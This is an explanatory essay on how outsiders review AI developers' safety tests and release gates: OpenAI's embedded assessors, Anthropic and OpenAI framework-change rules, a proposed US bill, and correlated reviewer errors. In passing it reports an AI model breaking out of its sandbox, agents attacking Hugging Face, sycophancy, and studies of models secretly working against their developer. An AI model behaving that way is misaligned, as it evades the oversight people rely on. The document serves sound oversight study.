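
The exercise was closer to an independent evaluation than to a methodology review, because each company used its own tests and neither examined the other's. It could reveal behaviour that a model's developer had missed, but not which of the developer's tests had failed to catch it. Bowman and colleagues write that testing OpenAI's models helped Anthropic improve its own tools, but they do not list the improvements. OpenAI notes that GPT-5, which it launched later that summer, did substantially better on sycophancy and misuse.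 Many things change between two models, so this is weak evidence that the exercise helped. No release depended on the exercise, since all the models were already public.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a first round of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitment to independent assessment under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

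The table summarises what each organisation will do. It draws on OpenAI's announcement as quoted in thezvi, a newsletter by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Assessor | Subject | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's post-training alignment evaluations | Selected public and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour, some researchers |
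| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

Transluce's task is the most relevant to gate changes because it will review the tests themselves. Reviewing their quality means checking whether each test measures what it should, and reviewing their coverage means looking for kinds of misbehaviour that no test would catch. Coverage was the weakness in July 2026, when OpenAI's tests had not shown that its long-running model would break out of its sandbox. A reviewer whose only job was to look for gaps might have asked what the model would do after being blocked for an hour.

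The first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce will see the tests, their results and OpenAI's safety case, the company's written argument that a model is safe enough. It won't yet learn how OpenAI uses the results in release decisions. An unreliable test of whether models deceive their users, for example, would be an urgent problem if a good score could let a model through a release gate, but much less urgent if engineers used the test only for debugging.

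A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would fill this gap. Transluce would get broader access, including information on how test results inform release decisions. So far, the two organisations have only said that they both intend to do it. According to thezvi, Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public may therefore not hear about weak tests of a model before it is released, when a warning would be most useful.

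A six-person team at Apollo has four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for working against OpenAI, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that no model has tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety.

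METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is assessing. OpenAI acknowledges that this is less than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. A second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models, still depends on an agreement about its scope.

### Interviews, redactions and publication

Apollo may talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

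OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two planned reports, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. These terms are better for readers than those in the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025, which required assessors to get written approval before publishing anything. METR had already obtained stronger terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which notes that the participating companies had no right to approve it.

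Critics agree that the four organisations are capable but argue that OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessor's team. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but readers can check the claim about team members against the terms themselves.

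OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep" and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

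Both descriptions can be true. METR may need transcripts from a training run far more than office messages, and open access to Slack would expose trade secrets and private conversations unrelated to safety. But a review of test methods often depends on informal knowledge. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, the only warning came from testers who felt something was off. An outsider who saw only the scores, or spoke only to employees chosen by managers, might not have heard about that warning.

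A recent dispute may make employees more cautious. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. The three have since criticised the new programme, arguing that its terms let OpenAI hide whatever it wants. One recalled that outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access during the researcher's last week at the company, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

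The newsletter takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. OpenAI is entitled to protect its secrets, and the researchers' criticism of the programme doesn't show what they shared. But employees who can't tell whether helping an assessor would count as leaking will probably say less. OpenAI could reassure them by giving staff written rules on what they may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

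### Advice and approval

All these outside organisations gave advice, and none could block a release. Companies sometimes describe the work in terms that suggest a larger role. OpenAI wrote in its model card that it had asked METR and the others to "review and validate" its method for gpt-oss, and in a later post it referred to "confirmation of the claims". But METR had not judged the release and still had concerns about how OpenAI defined its thresholds. A customer who read only the model card could easily think that METR had approved the model.

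A reviewer with the power to approve a release would need to see more than these reviewers did, starting with the pass mark, and to reach a verdict earlier. METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 came partly from weeks of public use, so before the release METR might have had to say that the evidence was insufficient. Some organisations may prefer to remain advisers, because after only six weeks inside a company they would be taking responsibility for a model that millions of people will use.

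Advice can still have some force if the developer has to answer it. OpenAI told METR why it had not adopted some of its recommendations, and it published its reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations from the gpt-oss reviewers. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI kept ProtocolQA in its criteria, and can ask whether the test made a High rating harder to reach. Publishing a review's findings can also lead to outside pressure on a company. NPR reports that a recent assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation. Legislators who read the findings may eventually have a say in what Anthropic does, although the assessors had none.

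## What do company policies and laws require before a gate changes?

Most outside reviews so far happened because a developer asked for them. Anthropic and OpenAI have written rules for changing their safety frameworks, but neither company needs outside approval to change them. The rules cover only the text of the frameworks, so staff can replace a test or loosen a grader without triggering the rules.

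### Who can change a framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and replaced version 3.3. The table compares its rules for changes with those in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet its legal obligations.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can propose a change? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group and senior managers, including the heads of safety, security and legal affairs |
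| Who approves it? | The board | Not named; the legal department runs the process |
| Who else must see it? | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults | For material changes, the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland |
| Can an outsider veto it? | No | No |
| When does the public find out? | By the day it takes effect | Within 30 days after a material change |
| Must the company give reasons? | No, it must only record the differences | Yes, for material changes |

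Anthropic has to publish a new version of its policy before using it. It doesn't have to explain the changes, although it often gives reasons in its changelog. OpenAI has to explain a material change but can do so afterwards. If OpenAI raised a pass mark on 1 September and released a model on 10 September, the public might not see the justification until 1 October.

OpenAI does not define "material" in the document. A small edit can matter a great deal, as when Google DeepMind reworded its threshold for AI that accelerates research. The person who wants an edit may also be the one who decides it is too small to explain.

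The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of Anthropic's directors, so the board has reason to listen to it, but the Trust can't block a change to the policy. At OpenAI, the two boards receive material changes "for oversight", which could mean anything from a vote to a briefing.

OpenAI's release decisions also depend on the High and Critical levels in its older Preparedness Framework, which the company was rewriting in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the framework needs to cover safeguards during training as well as at release. The company "intends to involve external organizations" but doesn't say whether they will review the new text before it takes effect.

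OpenAI was still using the old levels that autumn. It rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as Critical when it released the model on 5 November, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Later that month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, the wider coverage the company had promised in August.

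The rewrite could also leave OpenAI with two different thresholds. The Critical level for cyberattacks and the top tier in the Frontier Governance Framework now have almost the same wording. Both include a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. If OpenAI changes one definition, a reviewer should ask whether the other will change too and, if not, which one will decide whether a model is released.

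### Changes to the tests themselves

Anthropic has moved away from approving tests in advance. In October 2024, it replaced the tests specified in its policy with a requirement that staff argue a model is far enough from a dangerous threshold. It said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve beforehand. In March 2025, it also dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level before its models reached that level.

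The reason is sound, because waiting for a board meeting could keep a broken test in use. But Anthropic could have given the job to an engineer from another team.

Anthropic's Risk Reports don't fully make up for this. Each report must describe the tests and their results, and explain any missed safety goals and any noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last report. A careful reader could compare two reports and notice that a test had disappeared, but Anthropic doesn't have to explain changes to the tests.

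OpenAI changed its tests while assessing Astra, the model it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

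OpenAI rated Astra Critical based on this and other evidence, so there is little reason to suspect that it changed the test to make release easier. If Astra had done badly on the new version and received a lower rating, outsiders would have needed to know how OpenAI chose the 20 flaws. But a rule that requires an explanation only when the rating falls would be hard to apply, because staff often have to choose the test items before they know the result. Recording the choice every time would be simpler.

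Later that month, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended. It noted this in the changelog of Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, and added Astra's results on the new versions (OpenAI, 2026). This is good practice because any difference beyond chance between the same model's scores on the two versions comes from the test. But the note came after Astra's release, so it could not have helped anyone decide whether to release the model.

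### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

The first Preparedness Framework listed persuasion among the risks that could hold back a release. Its Critical level described content persuasive enough to make almost anyone act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new version as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk.

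OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion did not. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, quotes this argument and rejects it. The post accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but denies that this excuses OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to assess the decision, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. The model's answer is weak evidence, since a different prompt might have produced the opposite one.

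The old Critical level offers a better argument against the removal. A model that could persuade almost anyone to do almost anything could presumably get a bank employee to transfer money or a laboratory worker to hand over a virus, and both could cause severe harm. Ordinary political propaganda is harder to fit into the definition of severe harm. OpenAI could have kept the highest level and dropped the lower ones.

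OpenAI now argues that monitoring after release probably addresses many manipulation risks better than testing beforehand. This makes sense for an influence campaign, because a laboratory test can't detect 500 accounts posting the same message. But a test before release can measure how persuasive the model is compared with a human, which the company would want to know before millions of people use it.

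Thirteen months after the removal, a similar category returned in the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, among the four kinds of risk it covers. OpenAI describes tiers of increasing danger for the other three but not for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It has therefore not published what test result would make a model too manipulative to release.

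It is unclear whether anyone outside OpenAI reviewed the removal beforehand. A specialist in fraud or propaganda could have asked which old tests would continue, who would read the results, and which results would worry them. Those questions would have been useful even if OpenAI was right to move the category elsewhere.

### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy on what happens after a bad result. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, so Anthropic would have to wait if the measures weren't ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this promise on 24 February.

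Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can end this delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors have good safeguards, and its own are worse.

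Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with inadequate safeguards, and one competitor has a similar model with even weaker safeguards. Neither promise applies, so the policy allows Anthropic to go ahead. Version 3.1 made it clearer in April that Anthropic can still choose to pause.

Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would no longer be able to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is plausible, but it works best for a developer that is more careful than its rivals, and most developers probably believe they are.

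The new promises also give the least protection when companies are under the most pressure to launch on time, because the duty to delay disappears when a rival is close behind.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) concluded that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. It welcomed the new Risk Reports but noted that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises.

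On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automated AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Its rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. Someone at Anthropic had been pushing for the change for about a year, so this result can't have been the only cause. A reviewer would still want to know whether the company had expected to cross a threshold under the old rules.

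As with persuasion, the company did not need an outsider's consent. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to approve Risk Reports that rely on marginal risk, but not policy changes that make marginal-risk arguments easier to use.

### A threshold that also decides when outsiders are called in

Anthropic has repeatedly redefined its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 of its policy referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improved twice as fast or that researchers became twice as productive. Five weeks later, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the speed of improvement in AI capabilities.

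In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of $3 \times 3 = 9$. To fit two years of progress into one, AI would have to raise the yearly gain from 9 to $9 \times 9 = 81$. Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less, because they would still have to wait for chips and experiments.

Anthropic called the April edits minor and wrote that they did not significantly change the substance. Its later changelog, however, mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold to better reflect the original intention. Both descriptions may be sincere, since the people who wrote the definition knew what they meant by it. Readers' confusion was useful because it showed where the wording failed to convey that meaning. If Anthropic had published a draft and taken comments for a few weeks, it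 could have fixed the wording before the policy took effect.

Since version 3.4 in July, AI that only keeps progress from slowing does not meet the threshold. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the rate of progress, since two years of threefold gains multiply to ninefold. This would not count, because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and steady progress may never accelerate.

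That purpose is reasonable, but it means a model could do much of Anthropic's research without crossing this part of the threshold. The model could still cross the threshold another way, if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic must also seek an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and the report's public version omits too much for an outside safety researcher to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the public version omits too much. A narrower definition of automated research can therefore postpone a compulsory review, even unintentionally. The Trust can prevent this by requesting a review at any time, although the review may be private.

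Even a compulsory review may come too late to affect a decision. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, and may later require this. Risk Reports also appear every three to six months rather than with each new model. If a much more capable model comes out in between, Anthropic must publish an analysis of the model's risks, but the rule on compulsory outside review mentions only Risk Reports.

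Version 3.4 also changed the internal audience for the complete report. Anthropic used to promise it to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with minimal deletions. The change is understandable because the company is growing and some of the information is highly sensitive, but it means fewer people can notice when an important passage is missing from the public version.

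### What the law adds

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which supports the EU AI Act. OpenAI has to assess the framework at least once every 12 months. In the framework, it also promises to publish its reasons for material changes.

For the EU, the public document is only a summary of a fuller safety framework, so OpenAI could change details that the summary leaves out, and the public might not know.

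OpenAI also has to update its report on a model in the EU if it has good reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The company's examples are further training that changes what the model can do, riskier uses and a serious incident, but none is a fault in the tests. Suppose OpenAI discovers after a release that a grader had rejected correct answers on a test of hacking skills. The evidence that the model was safe would be weaker, even though the model hadn't changed. The general rule should cover this case, but it would help if the company listed it as an example.

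OpenAI checks every six months whether a report needs updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The first exception makes sense when the old measurement was right, but a developer shouldn't use it to avoid correcting a wrong one.

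Outside advice is optional throughout the document. OpenAI "may" ask independent evaluators to test a model or to help its Safety Advisory Group judge a release, but it does not promise to show them a new test before relying on it.

### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in the US Congress would go further. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as creating a national system in which a developer's duties depend on its size.

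The most detailed description of the bill is in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter amuse that expresses concern about the bill's effect on new companies. Large developers would have to publish a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. Very large developers would also need continuing assessment by an organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. That organisation would judge whether following the framework as written would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when staff use the model inside the company.

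The second duty matters much more for gate changes. If a developer raises its limit for dangerous failures from 5% to 8% and then releases a model that fails 7% of the time, an auditor who checks only compliance would find nothing wrong, because the developer followed its own rule. An assessor who judges the framework could object that 8% is too high.

Few companies would face that stricter check, which would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the previous three years. A developer with $4 billion in revenue and $12 billion in spending would need only the compliance audit, although its models might be just as dangerous. The thresholds spare small companies a large expense, but spending is probably a better guide to a model's power than revenue.

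The newsletter mainly objects that licensing could create a shortage of assessors. If only a few organisations qualified, a developer might wait months for an appointment and run out of money. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the assessor market every year. These studies might reveal a shortage but wouldn't fix it. The problem could be worse for gate changes, because developers correct their tests far more often than they rewrite their frameworks, and an assessor who had to approve every corrected answer key would soon fall behind.

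The commerce secretary would also get an emergency power to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Officials would be unlikely to use this power against an ordinary gate change, because a loosened grader would rarely look like an imminent catastrophe.

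Some legislators want the government to do the reviewing itself. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that outside audits are not enough and that the most advanced models need mandatory government review. A public agency would answer to voters, but it would have to compete with AI companies to hire people who can find faults in a grader.

The bill had made little progress by mid-September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought it could become part of a larger package ready for a vote in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic representative from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside auditing.

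The office of Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic cosponsor, told Saxena that the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A single national rule would be easier for developers to follow. But if Congress weakened the outside assessment before passing the bill, states might have less power to make up for it.

### Testing the model or reviewing the tests

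Laws and policies often use terms such as "independent assessment" for very different jobs. The EU code, for example, requires independent outside testing, with an exception for models similarly safe to ones already assessed. But an outside laboratory can test a model without seeing the developer's own tests or judging a change to them.

| Outside check | What the outsider examines | Could it catch a bad change to a test? |
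|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Whether Anthropic followed its main procedures | Only if the change broke a procedure |
| Anthropic's outside review of a Risk Report | The evidence, the reasoning and the level of risk | Yes, but perhaps after the decision |
| Outside advice under OpenAI's framework | Whatever OpenAI asks about | Only if OpenAI asks |
| FRONTIER Act yearly audit (proposed) | Whether the developer follows its framework | Only if the framework forbids the change |
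| FRONTIER Act continuing assessment (proposed) | Whether the framework is good enough | Perhaps, if the assessor looks at individual tests |

Anthropic's review of Risk Reports is the closest to a requirement that the tests be reviewed. Reviewers must assess the strength of the analysis, and Anthropic wants reviewers who know how a test can mislead. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic argues that outside bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate, but it hasn't given its own reviewers that power.

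OpenAI's framework does not require Transluce's review of its alignment tests, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

How much an outsider notices depends on what they were asked to check. In the invented example, the developer cleared its release gate by dropping 20 scenarios as faulty. A laboratory testing the model might run its own scenarios and never learn about the dropped ones. A compliance auditor would check that the right manager had signed the form. Only someone assigned to review the suite would be likely to read the dropped scenarios and ask how staff had chosen them.

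## Do outside reviewers miss the same things as the developer?

An outsider who reads every dropped scenario can still miss the same faults as the developer. If both learned to test models in the same way, they may make the same assumption about what a grader should accept, and neither will check it. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they miss the same faults more often than they would by chance. Researchers have found strongly correlated errors among AI models that judge text or answer questions. Nobody seems to have published a measurement for people who review AI evaluation suites, so how much a second human review usually adds is unknown.

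### How correlation weakens a second review

Suppose a suite contains 100 faults, and the developer and an outside reviewer each miss 30 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the reviewer will also miss about 30% of the developer's 30, so about nine faults will go undetected. If they miss the same 30, the outside review will add nothing.

Most cases probably lie somewhere in between. If the developer misses a fault with probability $p_A$, the reviewer misses it with probability $p_B$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, then

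$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p_A p_B + \rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) use this relation in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* to study how much one AI system adds when it audits another. The first term is the chance that both miss the fault if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the extra risk from correlation.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Faults that both miss, out of 100 | Extra faults the reviewer finds |
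|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

When the developer and the reviewer miss the same share of faults, the reviewer's contribution shrinks in direct proportion to $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.5$, the reviewer contributes half as much as one whose misses are unrelated to the developer's.

Hiring more reviewers of the same kind helps less than their number suggests. Survey researchers have a similar problem, because interviewing ten neighbours reveals less about a country than interviewing ten strangers. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965 for surveys. If $n$ reviewers all have the same correlation with one another, they are worth

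$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Five reviewers at $\rho = 0.5$ count as 1.67, and no number of them can count as more than two.

The formula comes from comparing how much averages vary by chance, so it suits a panel that averages its members' pass marks. But finding a fault takes only one reviewer who notices it and can prove it. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how many faults a panel of three or more will miss.

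Suppose the developer and four outsiders each miss 30% of faults, with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. If about 18% of the faults are impossible for any of them to find, and each person misses 15% of the rest at random, all five together still miss about 18%, only slightly less than the 19.5% that any two of them would miss. If some faults are harder to find than others but none is impossible, all five might miss only about 11%. In both cases, the developer would do better with a single outsider who also missed 30% of faults but whose misses were unrelated to its own, since the two would miss only 9%.

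### Programs and AI models that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To make a critical system more reliable, they could have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and use the most common output. This works well only if the versions fail at different times. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programs written independently to one specification. Ghanem and Al-Bander recount that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and that Knight and Leveson concluded the assumption was wrong.

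Programmers who work separately can still fail on the same inputs because some inputs are harder for everyone, as Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985. Suppose half the faults in a suite are easy, so that any reviewer misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that any reviewer misses 50%. Each reviewer misses 30% overall. Two reviewers with nothing in common who work separately will both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones. That is 13% of all faults, compared with the 9% that their overall miss rates would suggest, and it gives their misses a correlation of about 0.19.

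AI models have more in common than those programmers did, because they learn from similar data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether one statement followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones.

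All nine models were wrong on 51 problems. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent models with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so a developer that treats agreement among several AI graders as near-certainty would be wrong about one unanimous verdict in 11 on problems like these.

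Some of the shared errors may have been reasonable answers, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the problems came from those on which people disagreed most. But Kohli found a similar effective number, 2.0, when the models chose the better of two replies, which is closer to what an AI grader does. Kohli also reports higher effective numbers for the human annotators, from about 4.0 to 5.8. That comparison favors the annotators, because their own majority defined the correct answer and so could never be wrong.

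Using a model from a different company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency with a different measure of similarity. As companies switch to better AI graders, those graders may therefore increasingly make the same mistakes.

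This can distort a release gate in either direction. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used some models to grade others' answers. The judges tended to overrate weaker models, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, and to underrate stronger models, because they rejected correct answers they would not have given. A developer often has to grade its newest model with an older one. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the older model could mark correct answers wrong and make the new model look safer than it is. An outside laboratory that used a similar grader would probably confirm the low score.

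Majority voting also discards what only one reviewer knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. A company that asks five people to review a grader should therefore check every fault any of them reports, not just those most of them noticed.

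### AI reviewers that found different errors

AI reviewers don't always fail together. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 scientific papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning, and tested 12 AI reviewing systems on them. They compared six reviewing set-ups on the astrophysics papers and found correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 in which errors each pair detected. (The correlation is the same for misses.)

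The misses of two of the best systems had a correlation of 0.27. One was Skepthical, the researchers' own system, which has separate parts for checking citations, mathematics and numbers. The other was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with instructions based on Skepthical's. Skepthical missed 29.4% of the errors and Claude Code missed 39.0%. According to the formula, about 17% of the errors would be missed by both systems, so adding Claude Code would catch roughly 40% of the errors that Skepthical missed.

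The two systems probably found different errors because they worked differently. Skepthical had to open the papers an author cited. Claude Code could have opened them but never did, and instead wrote programs to check calculations. The two systems' correlation on errors in citations and numbers was only about 0.04. Giving two reviewers different tools, and making sure they use them, may therefore matter as much as choosing different people or models.

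Two reviewers can miss many of the same errors even when their misses are nearly independent. Skepthical's and Claude Code's misses had almost no correlation, but Skepthical missed 53% of the citation errors and Claude Code missed 73%, so about 40% would get past both. A company needs to know how often each reviewer misses faults as well as how alike the reviewers are.

The study covers only errors that an AI model had planted, and a panel of AI models decided whether each review had found them. A person checked those decisions for one paper. The study is good evidence that AI reviewers can differ, but its figures might change for natural errors or for other kinds of documents, such as an evaluation suite.

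### Why human reviewers may be alike

Few people test the most capable models, and they often learn from one another. Those who trained in the same research groups may have learned the same way of drawing out a model's abilities, and so overlook the same weak prompt. A former employee of the developer knows where its tests tend to break, but may also have absorbed its idea of a normal result. Even a funder that never interferes can make reviewers more alike by paying for work on some dangers and not others.

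Outside reviewers may also share the developer's threat model, a description of who might cause harm and how. If both imagine a lone novice asking a chatbot for help with a virus, neither may ask what a trained team could do with the same chatbot. If both use standard testing software that cuts off long answers, they will get the same wrong score and take the match as confirmation.

Otherwise different reviewers can miss the same things when they rely on the developer's documents. The outside reviewers of gpt-oss started from OpenAI's own draft and transcripts. This saved them a great deal of work, but it also gave them OpenAI's account of what mattered from the start. Reviewers may also miss whatever the documents omit. METR learned of the gap in Anthropic's scan of training tasks only because Anthropic told it privately.

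AI assistants are a newer source of similarity between reviewers. Two experts from different countries and professions may start with the same list of problems if both first ask the same chatbot what is wrong with a test. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews as AI-generated. AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores.

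Banning AI assistance might not solve this, because some reviewers would use it anyway. Baumann and colleagues report that another conference, ICML 2026, flagged about 1% of its reviews for breaking a ban the reviewers had accepted. A company could instead ask reviewers to record their own findings before consulting an AI model. It could then compare their findings from before and after to see how much the model had added.

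There is some encouraging evidence that people who read the same paper tend to comment on different things. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The points raised by pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, and those raised by pairs of human reviewers by only 3.1%. By another measure, one human reviewer raised 25.8% of the points in another's review.

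But a reviewer who doesn't mention a fault may have seen it and thought it too small to include. The researchers also had no complete list of each paper's faults, so they couldn't count the ones that every reviewer missed. Low overlap is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't measure $\rho$.

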